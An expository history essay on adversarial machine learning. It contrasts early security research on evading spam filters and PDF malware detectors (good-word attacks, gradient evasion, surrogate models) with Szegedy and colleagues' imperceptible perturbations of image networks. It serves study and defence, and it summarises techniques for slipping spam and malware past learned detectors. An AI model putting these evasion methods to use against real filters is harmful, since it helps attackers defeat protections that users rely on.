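# What early research on evading classifiers anticipated and missed about the weaknesses of deep networks

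## Two lines of research on fooling classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Spam filters, malware detectors and programs that label photographs are all classifiers. Most compute a score for the input and compare it with a threshold, or compute one score per class and pick the highest. An attacker can try to get a wrong answer by changing the input rather than the program. Security researchers call this an evasion attack if the change comes after training. Researchers who work with images use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies them. In their papers, the alteration is usually very slight.

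Different groups of researchers developed the two vocabularies. From 2004 on, security researchers studied how spammers and malware writers get past filters, most of which were simple by today's standards. In late 2013, a separate group trying to understand how deep neural networks recognise images found that changes too small for a person to notice could make the networks fail. A much larger literature grew from that finding, and researchers disagree about how much of it was new.

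### Four kinds of classifier

A linear classifier assigns a numerical weight to every feature of the input, such as the presence of a word or the brightness of a pixel. It computes the score g(x) = w·x + b by multiplying each feature by its weight, adding up the products, and adding a fixed offset b. Many early spam filters were linear even though their designers described them in terms of probability. Naive Bayes, the most popular, estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent. Taking logarithms turns the estimate into a sum with one term per word.

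A support vector machine with a kernel scores an input x by its similarity to training examples xᵢ, using g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b. Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's class, αᵢ is the weight the example received in training, and the kernel k measures similarity. With the common RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), similarity is close to 1 for nearby points and falls towards 0 with distance. The boundary between the classes can therefore curve, unlike a linear classifier's.

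A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests (is this file larger than 40 kilobytes?) that ends in a number or a class. Random forests and boosted trees combine the results of many trees. The combined score changes in jumps, and only when a feature crosses a value at which some tree splits, so a small change to a feature usually has no effect.

A deep network passes its input through many layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it, such as a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights together. An image network learns its own intermediate features from raw pixels, whereas older methods often relied on features that people had designed.

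### Gradients and norms

The gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇g(x), gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature increases and the others stay fixed. A small change δ moves the score by about ∇g(x)·δ, so an attacker who wants a lower score can step against the gradient, recompute it, and step again. Training a network also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights while keeping the inputs fixed.

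For a linear classifier, the gradient is w at every input, and the approximation is exact. For kernel machines and networks, the gradient varies with the input but can still be calculated, layer by layer in a network. Trees have no useful gradient, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, but they can still be attacked. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) wrote the attack on a set of trees as an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and used a solver to find the nearest input that the trees would classify differently. On a digit-recognition task, both boosted trees and random forests were extremely easy to evade.

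"Nearest" requires a measure of distance, which a norm provides. Suppose an attacker changes three features by 3, −4 and 0. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes and gives 7. The l2 norm is ordinary distance and gives 5. The l-infinity norm takes the size of the largest change and gives 4. An attacker's perturbation budget is a cap on one of these numbers. Against a linear score, the best attack under an l1 budget changes only the feature with the heaviest weight, while an l-infinity budget allows a small change to every feature. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli, two security researchers at the University of Cagliari, write that l2 and l-infinity attacks on images blur the whole picture imperceptibly, while l1 attacks alter a few pixels heavily, like salt and pepper.

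### Good words

A linear spam filter might give "viagra" a weight of +3.0 and "free" a weight of +1.5, with an offset of −2.0. A message with both words scores 3.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 2.5, and the filter blocks it because the score is above zero. If the spammer adds three words that weigh −1.0 each, such as "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday", the score drops to −0.5 and the message passes with the advertisement intact. If the filter records each word as present (1) or absent (0), the l1 size of the change is 3, the number of words added.

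The spammer's difficulty is finding out which words have negative weights. Lowd and Meek measured how hard that was in their 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Their data came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to mark their mail as spam or legitimate. They used 500,000 messages from before May 2004 for training and 10,000 from the first eight days of May, sent to different users, for testing. They built a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression. Both consist of weights and a threshold, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights to separate the two classes directly. The filters used just under 290,000 features.

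Lowd and Meek let each filter block 10% of legitimate mail. Some of that 10% reflects users' labelling mistakes, and the filters were easier to fool in a brief trial at 5%. They then rescaled the weights so that the median spam message each filter caught scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On that scale, adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

An attacker with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Frequent English words helped, but the attack needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam worked far better, and anyone could find them by comparing public collections of news or Usenet posts with a public archive of spam.

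An attacker who can send test messages and see the verdicts has a more reliable method. It starts from one legitimate message and one spam message and turns the first into the second, a word at a time, until the verdict flips. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both probably lie close to the threshold. The attacker adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that is only just spam, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. A longer variant finds the heaviest of these good words by setting them against spammy ones, as if on a balance. These are the numbers of words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages that each attack took:

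| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with the best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Testing, first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Testing, heaviest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Before any attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes and missed 31% less spam, yet nine words were enough to beat it. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to release the median blocked message, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million through, so sixty thousand would not be excessive.

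Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. In a preliminary trial, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the retrained filters were tested against the same word lists they had just learned from. The remedy also depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" is possible.

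### From spam filters to image networks

The academic study of the problem was then about a year old. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, August 2004) had described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for every feature changed. The adversary stops when the penalty exceeds the gain, since a spammer has no use for a message too garbled to sell anything. Dalvi and colleagues also had in mind intrusion detection, fraud, counter-terrorism and web search, where site owners manipulate pages to climb the rankings. Their adversary knew everything about the classifier. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper from 2005, and gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier, through queries alone, to attack it. They penalized the adversary's changes by a weighted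 l1 distance, with a separate penalty per unit of change for each feature.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, widened the question to learning systems in general. Their taxonomy, published in March 2006, sorts attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack tampers with the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system.
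- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. In an indiscriminate attack, any error of the right kind will do. The two are ends of a continuous scale.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes unusable.

A good word attack is exploratory and violates integrity. Biggio and Roli put adversarial examples for deep networks in the same category, and no other category seems to fit them. Parts of the scheme are still in use. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies attackers' goals by availability, integrity or privacy. Barreno and colleagues also pointed to a January 2004 talk in which the programmer John Graham-Cumming described training a second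 spam filter on the decisions of the first and using it to find words that would get spam through.

In 2007 the subject reached NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with a workshop called *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. Its aims included starting a conversation between security and machine-learning researchers and finding out whether different security applications had problems, and perhaps solutions, in common.

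Two papers appeared within three months of each other. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* at a conference in Prague in late September 2013. It described a gradient attack that worked on kernel machines and neural networks as well as linear classifiers. Their main case was malware hidden in PDF files. They limited the distance between the original and the altered file, and explained that such a limit should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. The limit did not depend on whether a person would notice the change.

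*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), posted on 21 December 2013, reported that imperceptible changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. The work came from an effort to understand how networks that had recently become very good at recognition arrive at their answers, not from a need to stop spammers or malware writers. The paper's other result concerns what the individual units inside a network represent. In December 2014 Ian Goodfellow, one of the seven researchers on that paper, followed it with an explanation of the failures and a fast way to produce them.

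In a lecture, Goodfellow (2018) explains the timing by saying that until about 2013, machine learning struggled even on ordinary test data, so few people were interested in another way to cause mistakes. In an earlier article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow recalls that nearly any input could fool an object recogniser and that it was surprising when the recogniser worked. Security researchers could not wait for better accuracy, because spammers were already attacking the filters in use.

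### Three views

People disagree about the significance of this sequence, but nobody seriously disputes the dates. A timeline in Goodfellow's (2016) lecture slides also starts with Dalvi and colleagues and puts Biggio's attack before the work on images.

Biggio and Roli argue that security researchers had already found the weakness, and that the work on deep networks largely rediscovered it. A second view is that deep networks revealed something new, because models that classified ordinary images as well as people did made mistakes when the images were changed in ways people could not see. A third view is that imperceptible changes are the wrong thing to study, since real attackers seldom need to keep their changes that small.

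The first two views differ on whether an image network fails for the same reason as a spam filter with a few heavy weights or for a reason of its own. They also differ on how much of the earlier attack methods and defences still worked on deep networks, and on whether the later researchers knew of the earlier work and credited it. The third view concerns what an attacker is free to change. A spammer, for example, can add a hundred words to a message as long as the customer still reads the advertisement. This view is compatible with either of the others, and Biggio and Roli themselves call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed.

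## The view that security researchers had already found the weakness

Biggio and Roli write in *Wild Patterns* that researchers on deep networks had been "independently developing and re-discovering well-known phenomena". By then, more than 150 papers on fooling these networks had come out in two years. Many of them dated the subject to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their results at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about the field.

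They use "rediscovery" without implying copying, and describe the two gradient attacks of 2013, their own and the one by Szegedy and colleagues, as a parallel discovery by people who had started from different questions. They also soften "well-known" to "already known, to some extent" at one point. The strength of their claim varies by phenomenon, because some had been in print for a decade and others for a few months.

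### The record before 2013

The oldest evidence concerns linear classifiers. By 2005, work by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek had shown that a few well-chosen words could get spam through a filter. Biggio and Roli call the altered messages the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. Before 2010, researchers were already working on a remedy, which was to train filters to spread their weight more evenly over the words so that a spammer would have to change more of them. The maximum entropy filter that Lowd and Meek beat with nine words shows why this might help, since it had so much of its weight on so few features.

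Spammers had even attacked programs that read images. In 2006 they began putting their text into pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded with character recognition software, and spammers then added noise to the pictures to defeat it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call this "adversarial noise". It had the same purpose as the changes made in later adversarial images, but unlike them it was random and about as noticeable as the clutter in a CAPTCHA.

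Biggio and Roli go back further still, to fake fingerprints moulded from a plastic-like material that fooled biometric scanners. This seems a weak precedent. An accurate copy of someone's finger is a forgery that would probably fool any scanner that couldn't tell skin from plastic, whereas a good word attack exploits the weights that one particular spam filter has learned.

Researchers in the area had also been meeting regularly. After the 2007 workshop at NIPS, they met every year from 2008 at a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, held alongside a major computer security conference, and in 2012 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre. The journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on the subject in 2010. So by 2013 the field was established, with its own vocabulary and list of open problems. It is harder to settle whether the field had found the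 particular weakness that deep networks became famous for.

### The claimed rediscoveries

Biggio and Roli name several ideas from the work on deep networks that they trace to earlier security research:

- An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can train a surrogate model, attack that, and use the result on the real target. Researchers later did this to deep networks, including networks whose designers had made the gradients hard to use.
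- Inputs made for one model also fool another. Biggio and Roli say that their 2013 experiments were the first to show this transfer, at least between two models of the same kind trained on different data.
- An attacker can take many small gradient steps and return to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. This method, now called projected gradient descent, reappeared in 2018 as an attack on deep networks.
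- An attacker does better to aim for a confident wrong answer than for the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used a similar idea in 2017 to break several defences for deep networks.
- Malware detectors that learn from data are open to evasion. Biggio and Roli complain that a 2017 paper on adversarial examples made this look like a new threat.
- Dalvi and colleagues retrained their spam filter on simulated attacks in 2004, which Biggio and Roli consider "not very different" from adversarial training. Biggio, Roli and a colleague proposed in 2008 to randomise a classifier's answers so that attackers would learn less from them, and that idea came back as a defence for deep networks too.

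Some of these ideas were much older than others. Retraining was nearly ten years old when Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper. Surrogate models have a forerunner in the second spam filter that Graham-Cumming described in 2004, and Biggio and Roli had already used the high-confidence aim against linear classifiers. But by Biggio and Roli's own account, the transfer experiment and their use of projected gradients against nonlinear classifiers date from the September 2013 paper. They can fairly claim priority for both, but Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper only three months later, so it is odd to call either one well known by then.

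A good deal of the case therefore rests on that one paper and on what it showed.

### The belief that nonlinear classifiers were safe

By 2013, people who knew how easy it was to evade linear classifiers had begun to hope that nonlinear ones would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) provided striking evidence for this in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. Their malware detector ignored a PDF file's content and used only its structure. A PDF is roughly a tree of objects, and each feature was a path through the tree, such as /Pages/Count (the number of pages) or /OpenAction/JS (a script that runs when someone opens the file). The detector recorded which of 6,087 such paths a file contained. In the laboratory, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and raised ten false alarms on more than 90,000 harmless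 ones.

Šrndić and Laskov then tried to evade their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model but could only add content to a file, since removing content might break the attack. A decision tree trained on the same features was trivial to evade. The attacker finds a test, among those the tree applies to the file, where adding one path to the file would lead to the verdict "benign", and adds that path. Šrndić and Laskov therefore advised against using decision trees in any security application. Evading the linear support vector machine took moderate effort and was done with the equivalent of a good word attack.

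The file that had evaded the linear machine did not evade the RBF machine. Finding the best change for an RBF machine is a nonconvex problem, which means the score can have many local minima and a search that only ever lowers the score may stop at a poor one. Šrndić and Laskov therefore took the harmless file that the machine was most confident about and copied all of its features into each of 5,000 malicious files. The machine then missed 30 malicious files, up from 28. They report this as a success rate of 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same method cut the linear machine's detection accuracy to about 50%.

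They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation. They guessed that the attacker controls the paths in the file, while the RBF machine separates files in another space, "hidden behind" a nonlinear transformation that is hard to invert. They also suggested that a classifier's robustness and explainability might conflict, because the decision tree was the easiest of their models to understand and to evade, and the RBF machine was the hardest to understand and to evade.

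Biggio and Roli write, "Today we know that this hypothesis about the robustness of nonlinear classifiers is wrong". They object to the test, not its results. The disguise was good enough for a linear classifier, which adds up its features separately, so every harmless-looking path helps the attacker. An RBF machine compares the whole file with its training examples, and a malicious file stuffed with another file's paths may no longer resemble any of the harmless ones. When a classifier survives an attack that wasn't tailored to it, we learn very little about how it would do against a tailored one.

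Biggio and Roli say they read the Tübingen paper and asked how an attacker might invert the transformation after all. They realised that the attacker does not need to, because the gradient of the score already shows which features to change. Šrndić and Laskov, two of the resulting paper's eight authors, thus helped to overturn their own conjecture within the year.

The mathematics was older and came from medical research. More than a decade earlier, Golland, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, had trained an RBF classifier to tell the brain scans of people with schizophrenia from those of healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus. Doctors also needed to know how the shapes differed, so Golland asked which small change would make one example look more like the other group without altering anything irrelevant, and proved that for linear and RBF kernels the answer is the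 gradient. Biggio and colleagues credit this technique for explaining a classifier as the inspiration for their method of fooling one. Szegedy and colleagues would soon find, in much the same way, that a method for explaining a classifier could also be used to fool it.

### How the 2013 attack works

Earlier work on evasion had covered linear classifiers and those that divide the inputs so that one of the two classes forms a convex region, without dents or holes. Biggio and colleagues wanted a method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. They start from a malicious input x⁰ that the classifier catches. A positive score g(x) means malicious and a negative one means legitimate. The attacker's problem is then:

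minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the distance between the altered input and the original, and d_max is the perturbation budget. A score just below zero would be enough for the attacker, but the defender could then catch the input again by moving the threshold a little. So the attacker uses the whole budget to push the score as low as possible. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that produces an error.

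The budget represents the drawbacks to the attacker of modifying a sample. Biggio and colleagues suggest in their 2014 chapter that for malware it could be the increase in file size, because larger files take longer to transmit and so infect fewer machines.

The attacker lowers the score by stepping against the gradient. For a linear classifier that is always w. For a support vector machine with an RBF kernel it is:

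∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

In the formula, each training example xᵢ with a non-zero weight αᵢ contributes a vector along the line between itself and the input. When the attacker steps against the gradient, the legitimate examples pull the input towards themselves and the malicious ones push it away. The exponential gives nearby examples much more influence than distant ones. The attacker needs only this gradient from the "complex nonlinear transformation", and a computer can calculate it in a moment.

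The third kind of model was a neural network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Unit k weights input feature i by vₖᵢ and outputs δₖ, and a final sigmoid unit weights that output by wₖ. Working backwards through the two layers with the chain rule gives the slope for input feature i:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σ wₖδₖ(1 − δₖ)vₖᵢ

The factor g(1 − g) in front can leave the attacker with little slope to follow. It equals 0.25 when the network's output is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999, so the slope almost disappears when the network classifies a file as malicious with very high confidence.

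A low score can also mislead the attacker. Training fixes the score where there are training examples, and elsewhere it can take almost any value. Walking downhill may lead to a flat place that no real file comes near, where the input is still on the wrong side of the threshold. The danger is greater if the attacker is working with a surrogate, because the surrogate and the real target may disagree completely about such places. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

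minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum over n legitimate examples estimates how densely legitimate inputs cluster around x. In the malware tests, the kernel k was exp(−d/h) with h set to 10, so a legitimate file ten changes away contributed 0.37 to the sum and one fifty changes away contributed less than 0.01. The weight λ sets how much this density counts relative to the classifier's score. At zero, only the score matters, while a high λ moves the input towards clusters of legitimate examples and gives it their features. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component. It usually makes the path longer, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score, but it lowers the risk of getting stuck.

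The procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. Compute the gradient of the combined objective at the current input.
2. Take a step of fixed length in the opposite direction.
3. If the new input lies outside the budget, project it back, which means replacing it with a point on the edge of the permitted region. Under an l2 budget, one can do this by shrinking the whole change in proportion.
4. Stop when the objective no longer falls appreciably.

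Real files add further constraints. The features in the malware tests were counts of keywords in a PDF, which can change only by whole numbers. Biggio and colleagues explain in the 2014 chapter that the attacker in this case changes the single feature with the steepest slope, provided that the change is possible and lowers the objective. Keywords are easy to add, because the format lets anyone append a new version of a document to the old one, but removing them is risky because taking an embedded object out of a PDF tends to corrupt it. The attack therefore requires x⁰ ≤ x, meaning that no count may fall below its original value. Under this rule the l1 distance is the number of keywords added.

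### Results on malicious PDFs

Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 harmless ones from the web. They split them at random into a training set and a test set of 500 files each, did this five times, and averaged the results. They found about 100 different keywords in the files and capped each keyword's count at 100. They set each classifier's threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless files, and then measured how many malicious files got through as the number of keywords the attacker could add rose from 0 to 50.

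An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier almost always got past the linear support vector machine after 5 to 10 keyword additions. The method is crude in this case because the gradient never changes. The attacker adds the same keyword until its count reaches the cap, then moves on to the next best. The first keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file as laid out for quick viewing on the web. A designer could prevent this by recording only whether a keyword occurs, as Šrndić and Laskov had done with their paths. The attacker would then have to add several different features, which they regarded as a minor inconvenience.

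The RBF machine could also be evaded, but less easily. For at least one kernel setting, the attack often got stuck when it targeted only the score, and adding the mimicry component made it succeed much more often. Against the linear machine, mimicry only slowed the attacker down. The neural networks seemed much harder to evade than either machine.

In a second scenario, the attacker did not have the classifier but knew which features it used and what type of model it was. The attacker collected 100 files, used the target classifier to label them, and trained a surrogate on those labels. Attacks on the surrogate then got past the target almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of it. Using the true labels instead made little difference, because the target labeled nearly every file correctly. Biggio and Roli's claim to have been first with transfer rests on this experiment. It was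 a fairly easy test, since the surrogate was the same kind of model as the target and its data came from the same collection. Šrndić and Laskov had also already remarked that nothing prevents an attacker from gathering similar files and training a classifier on them.

The PDF results disprove the general belief that a nonlinear classifier is safe because an attacker cannot invert it. They do not show how the original Tübingen detector would have performed, because Biggio and colleagues used about 100 keyword counts instead of 6,087 paths, and far fewer files. With roughly 250 harmless files in each test set, a false alarm rate of 0.5% comes to about one file, so the thresholds cannot have been very precise. The RBF machine was more secure than the linear one, as Šrndić and Laskov had found, but by a much smaller margin than their figure of 0.025% suggested.

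A year later the Tübingen pair, Šrndić and Laskov, attacked somebody else's detector in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. The detector, PDFrate, was an online service that scored uploaded PDFs by how likely they were to be malicious. They added dummy content that PDF viewers ignore to 100 malicious files. When they knew only the features and could influence only about a third of them, they lowered the scores from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. When they also knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median fell to about 28%. They used working files against a system in actual use, whereas the 2013 experiments had altered lists of keyword counts and assumed that matching files would be easy to build.

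Biggio and Roli cite the PDFrate study as proof that nonlinear detectors are vulnerable, contrary to what Šrndić and Laskov had supposed. Nonlinear detectors in general are vulnerable, but Šrndić and Laskov's conjecture was about the RBF machine. PDFrate was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, which they had never trusted. In their first paper, they warned that a forest would have the same basic problem as a single tree and would only take more computing to evade. The evidence against their conjecture is still the keyword experiment of 2013.

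### The altered digit

In the 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues also attacked an image, as a "toy example" to show readers what the algorithm does. This was the closest the older field came to the pictures that later made adversarial examples famous. The researchers trained a classifier on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, to tell a 3 from a 7. Then they altered a 3 until the classifier classified it as a 7.

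The attack could change the image by an l1 distance of at most 5000/255, or 5,000 grey levels in total. This is enough to flip about 20 of the 784 pixels between black and white, a change of 255 levels each. Each step changed the image by ten levels, so the attack reached the limit after 500 steps. Without the mimicry component, the image crossed the threshold quickly and in the end only weakly resembled a 7. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) go further in *AdversariaLib*, which describes the software they released for such attacks, and write that the altered digits do not resemble a 7 "at all". With mimicry, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

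The version without mimicry does resemble the later findings in one way, since the classifier confidently labels the image a 7 and a person does not see a 7 in it. Anyone who had thought hard about that image in September 2013 might have wondered what a larger image classifier would do.

But the classifier was a linear support vector machine. Biggio and Roli later mistakenly described these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms. The 2013 paper and Corona and colleagues both give the kernel as linear. The distinction matters for the argument about priority because the older field had shown nonlinear classifiers failing on PDFs and a linear classifier failing on an image, but not a nonlinear classifier failing on an image.

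The study didn't test a deep network either. The neural networks in its PDF tests had a single hidden layer and about 100 inputs. Biggio and colleagues did state that their approach applies to any classifier with a differentiable score. That includes deep networks, so in that sense their method covered them before anyone had tried it on one. But this didn't establish how small a change the attack would need, and the results for their own neural networks, which looked like the safest models in the study, didn't suggest that a very small change would be enough to fool a deep network.

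Biggio and colleagues printed the results so that readers could see the difference. They did not intend the budget of 5,000 grey levels to hide anything, and they did not claim that a person would overlook the difference.

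## The view that deep networks revealed something new

The changes Biggio and colleagues made to their image of a handwritten 3 are easy to see. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, printed pairs of photographs that look the same. AlexNet, the deep network that had won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012, classified the first photograph of each pair correctly but labeled the second an ostrich, though none of the photographs showed one.

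People who call this a discovery can accept everything that happened in spam filtering. Spammers added words and malware writers added keywords, and anyone who compared the two versions could point to the additions. People who compared the original and altered photographs could see no difference between them.

### An attempt to interpret networks

Szegedy and colleagues began their study of what networks learn with individual units. Earlier researchers had collected the images to which a unit responded most strongly, noticed a common feature, such as white flowers, and concluded that the unit represented that feature. Szegedy's group tried the same with random combinations of units and got sets of images that seemed just as meaningful. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, Cosma Shalizi (2014) thought the evidence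 weak on both sides, because people are very good at finding a theme in a random collection.

The other experiment treated the network as a whole. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group set out to find the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's output, to learn which features determined that output. Golland had asked much the same question about brain scans. Szegedy's group expected noticeable changes to the background or the object's shape, and was surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

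In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy dates the finding to 2011 and says it went unpublished for almost two years because he was too lazy to publish it. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Wojciech Zaremba later proposed a joint paper on several odd properties of networks, and most of the other contributions were dropped. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, and that his earliest written record of the finding is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio, another neural network researcher. An unpublished result doesn't earn priority over a published one, but these dates make it very unlikely that the image work grew out of the PDF work.

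The finding contradicted an assumption that researchers had seldom stated. They hoped that deep networks would recognise images far from any training example, such as a familiar object from a new angle, but they took it for granted that a network would correctly classify images very close to an example. In symbols, there should be a small radius ε such that every altered image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε gets the same class as the original image x. This is a reasonable assumption for photographs, since a change nobody can see doesn't alter what a photograph shows. Many kernel methods rely on the same assumption, because they score an input by its similarity to nearby examples.

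Szegedy and colleagues describe networks as "fairly discontinuous", but strictly speaking, the score of an ordinary network is continuous. Unless an image lies exactly on a boundary, there is always some radius around it within which the label stays the same. That radius can be smaller than the eye can detect, so Shalizi's heading, which says the classifier "isn't perceptually continuous", is a better description.

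### Finding the nearest wrong answer

The method starts from an image x, whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l that the experimenter picks in advance. The problem is then:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier, r is the change, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the range that an image can have. Solving this exactly is hard, because the set of images with label l can have any shape. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

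minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is the same quantity that training reduces, and it is large when the network assigns label l a low probability. The weight c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label, and if it is too low, the image gets the new label but changes more than necessary. A line search tries different values of c to find the smallest change that still produces label l. For each value, the minimization uses box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a standard method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, so it usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps the pixel values within their limits.

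This procedure would find the nearest error if the network's loss were convex. Because the loss is not convex, the procedure gives only an upper limit on the distance to that error.

The choice of loss may also help explain why networks had looked so safe in the PDF experiments. Biggio and colleagues followed the slope of the network's output g, which contains the factor g(1 − g). When the network is very confident that a file is malicious, g is close to 1, so this factor is close to 0 and the slope is almost flat. If the attacker instead lowers −log(1 − g), the usual training loss for the label "legitimate", the factor becomes g and the slope stays steep.

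### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues report that their attack succeeded for every sample and every network they studied. Besides AlexNet and several small networks for MNIST digits, they attacked a very large network trained on about ten million YouTube images. They measured each change by √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and n is the number of pixel values. This is the l2 norm of the change divided by √n, and it gives a typical change per pixel. For AlexNet, the average over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They chose the printed examples at random.

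For MNIST they tested networks with hidden layers of sigmoid units, and also plain linear models, which compute one linear score per digit and choose the highest. Softmax is the function that turns such scores into probabilities. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, varied between the linear models. The last column gives the average change at which a model's accuracy fell to zero:

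| Model | Test error before the attack | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear softmax, heavier weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear softmax, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Softmax on features from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

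An autoencoder is a network that learns features by trying to reproduce its own input.

"Imperceptible" is accurate for the photographs but a slight overstatement for the MNIST digits. A change of 0.06 is about 15 grey levels per pixel, which is visible against a digit's black background, although nobody would misread the digit because of it. In Goodfellow's comparison of real digits, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest pair of different digits is a 4 and a 9, with an l2 distance of 2.83. Changing every pixel by 0.06 gives an l2 distance of about 1.7, more than half the distance between those two digits.

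The size of the change to the digits wasn't new either. The total change that Biggio and colleagues allowed in their altered 3 comes to 0.025 per pixel if the attack spreads it evenly, and to 0.16 if the attack uses it to flip 20 pixels completely. If Szegedy and colleagues had tested only digits, it would be hard to argue that they had seen anything very different.

They also compared their changes with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is about five times as large as the changes that made the two sigmoid networks misclassify every digit, yet it made them misclassify only 4% to 5%. At a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, which is why years of testing on noisy images hadn't exposed the problem.

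### Errors that other networks share

A network might have had these weaknesses because of accidents in its own training. To find out, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained one network on the first half and altered the test digits until it got all of them wrong. Then they showed the same altered digits to two other networks. These are the error rates, with random noise of about the same size for comparison:

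| Change to the test digits | Network with other layer sizes, same half | Network with the same layer sizes, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fooled the first network (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.8% | 2.7% |

An error rate of 5.9% is not much higher than the network's error rate of about 2% on ordinary test digits. But the method stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. When the change was larger, a network that shared no training examples with the first misclassified 43% of the digits.

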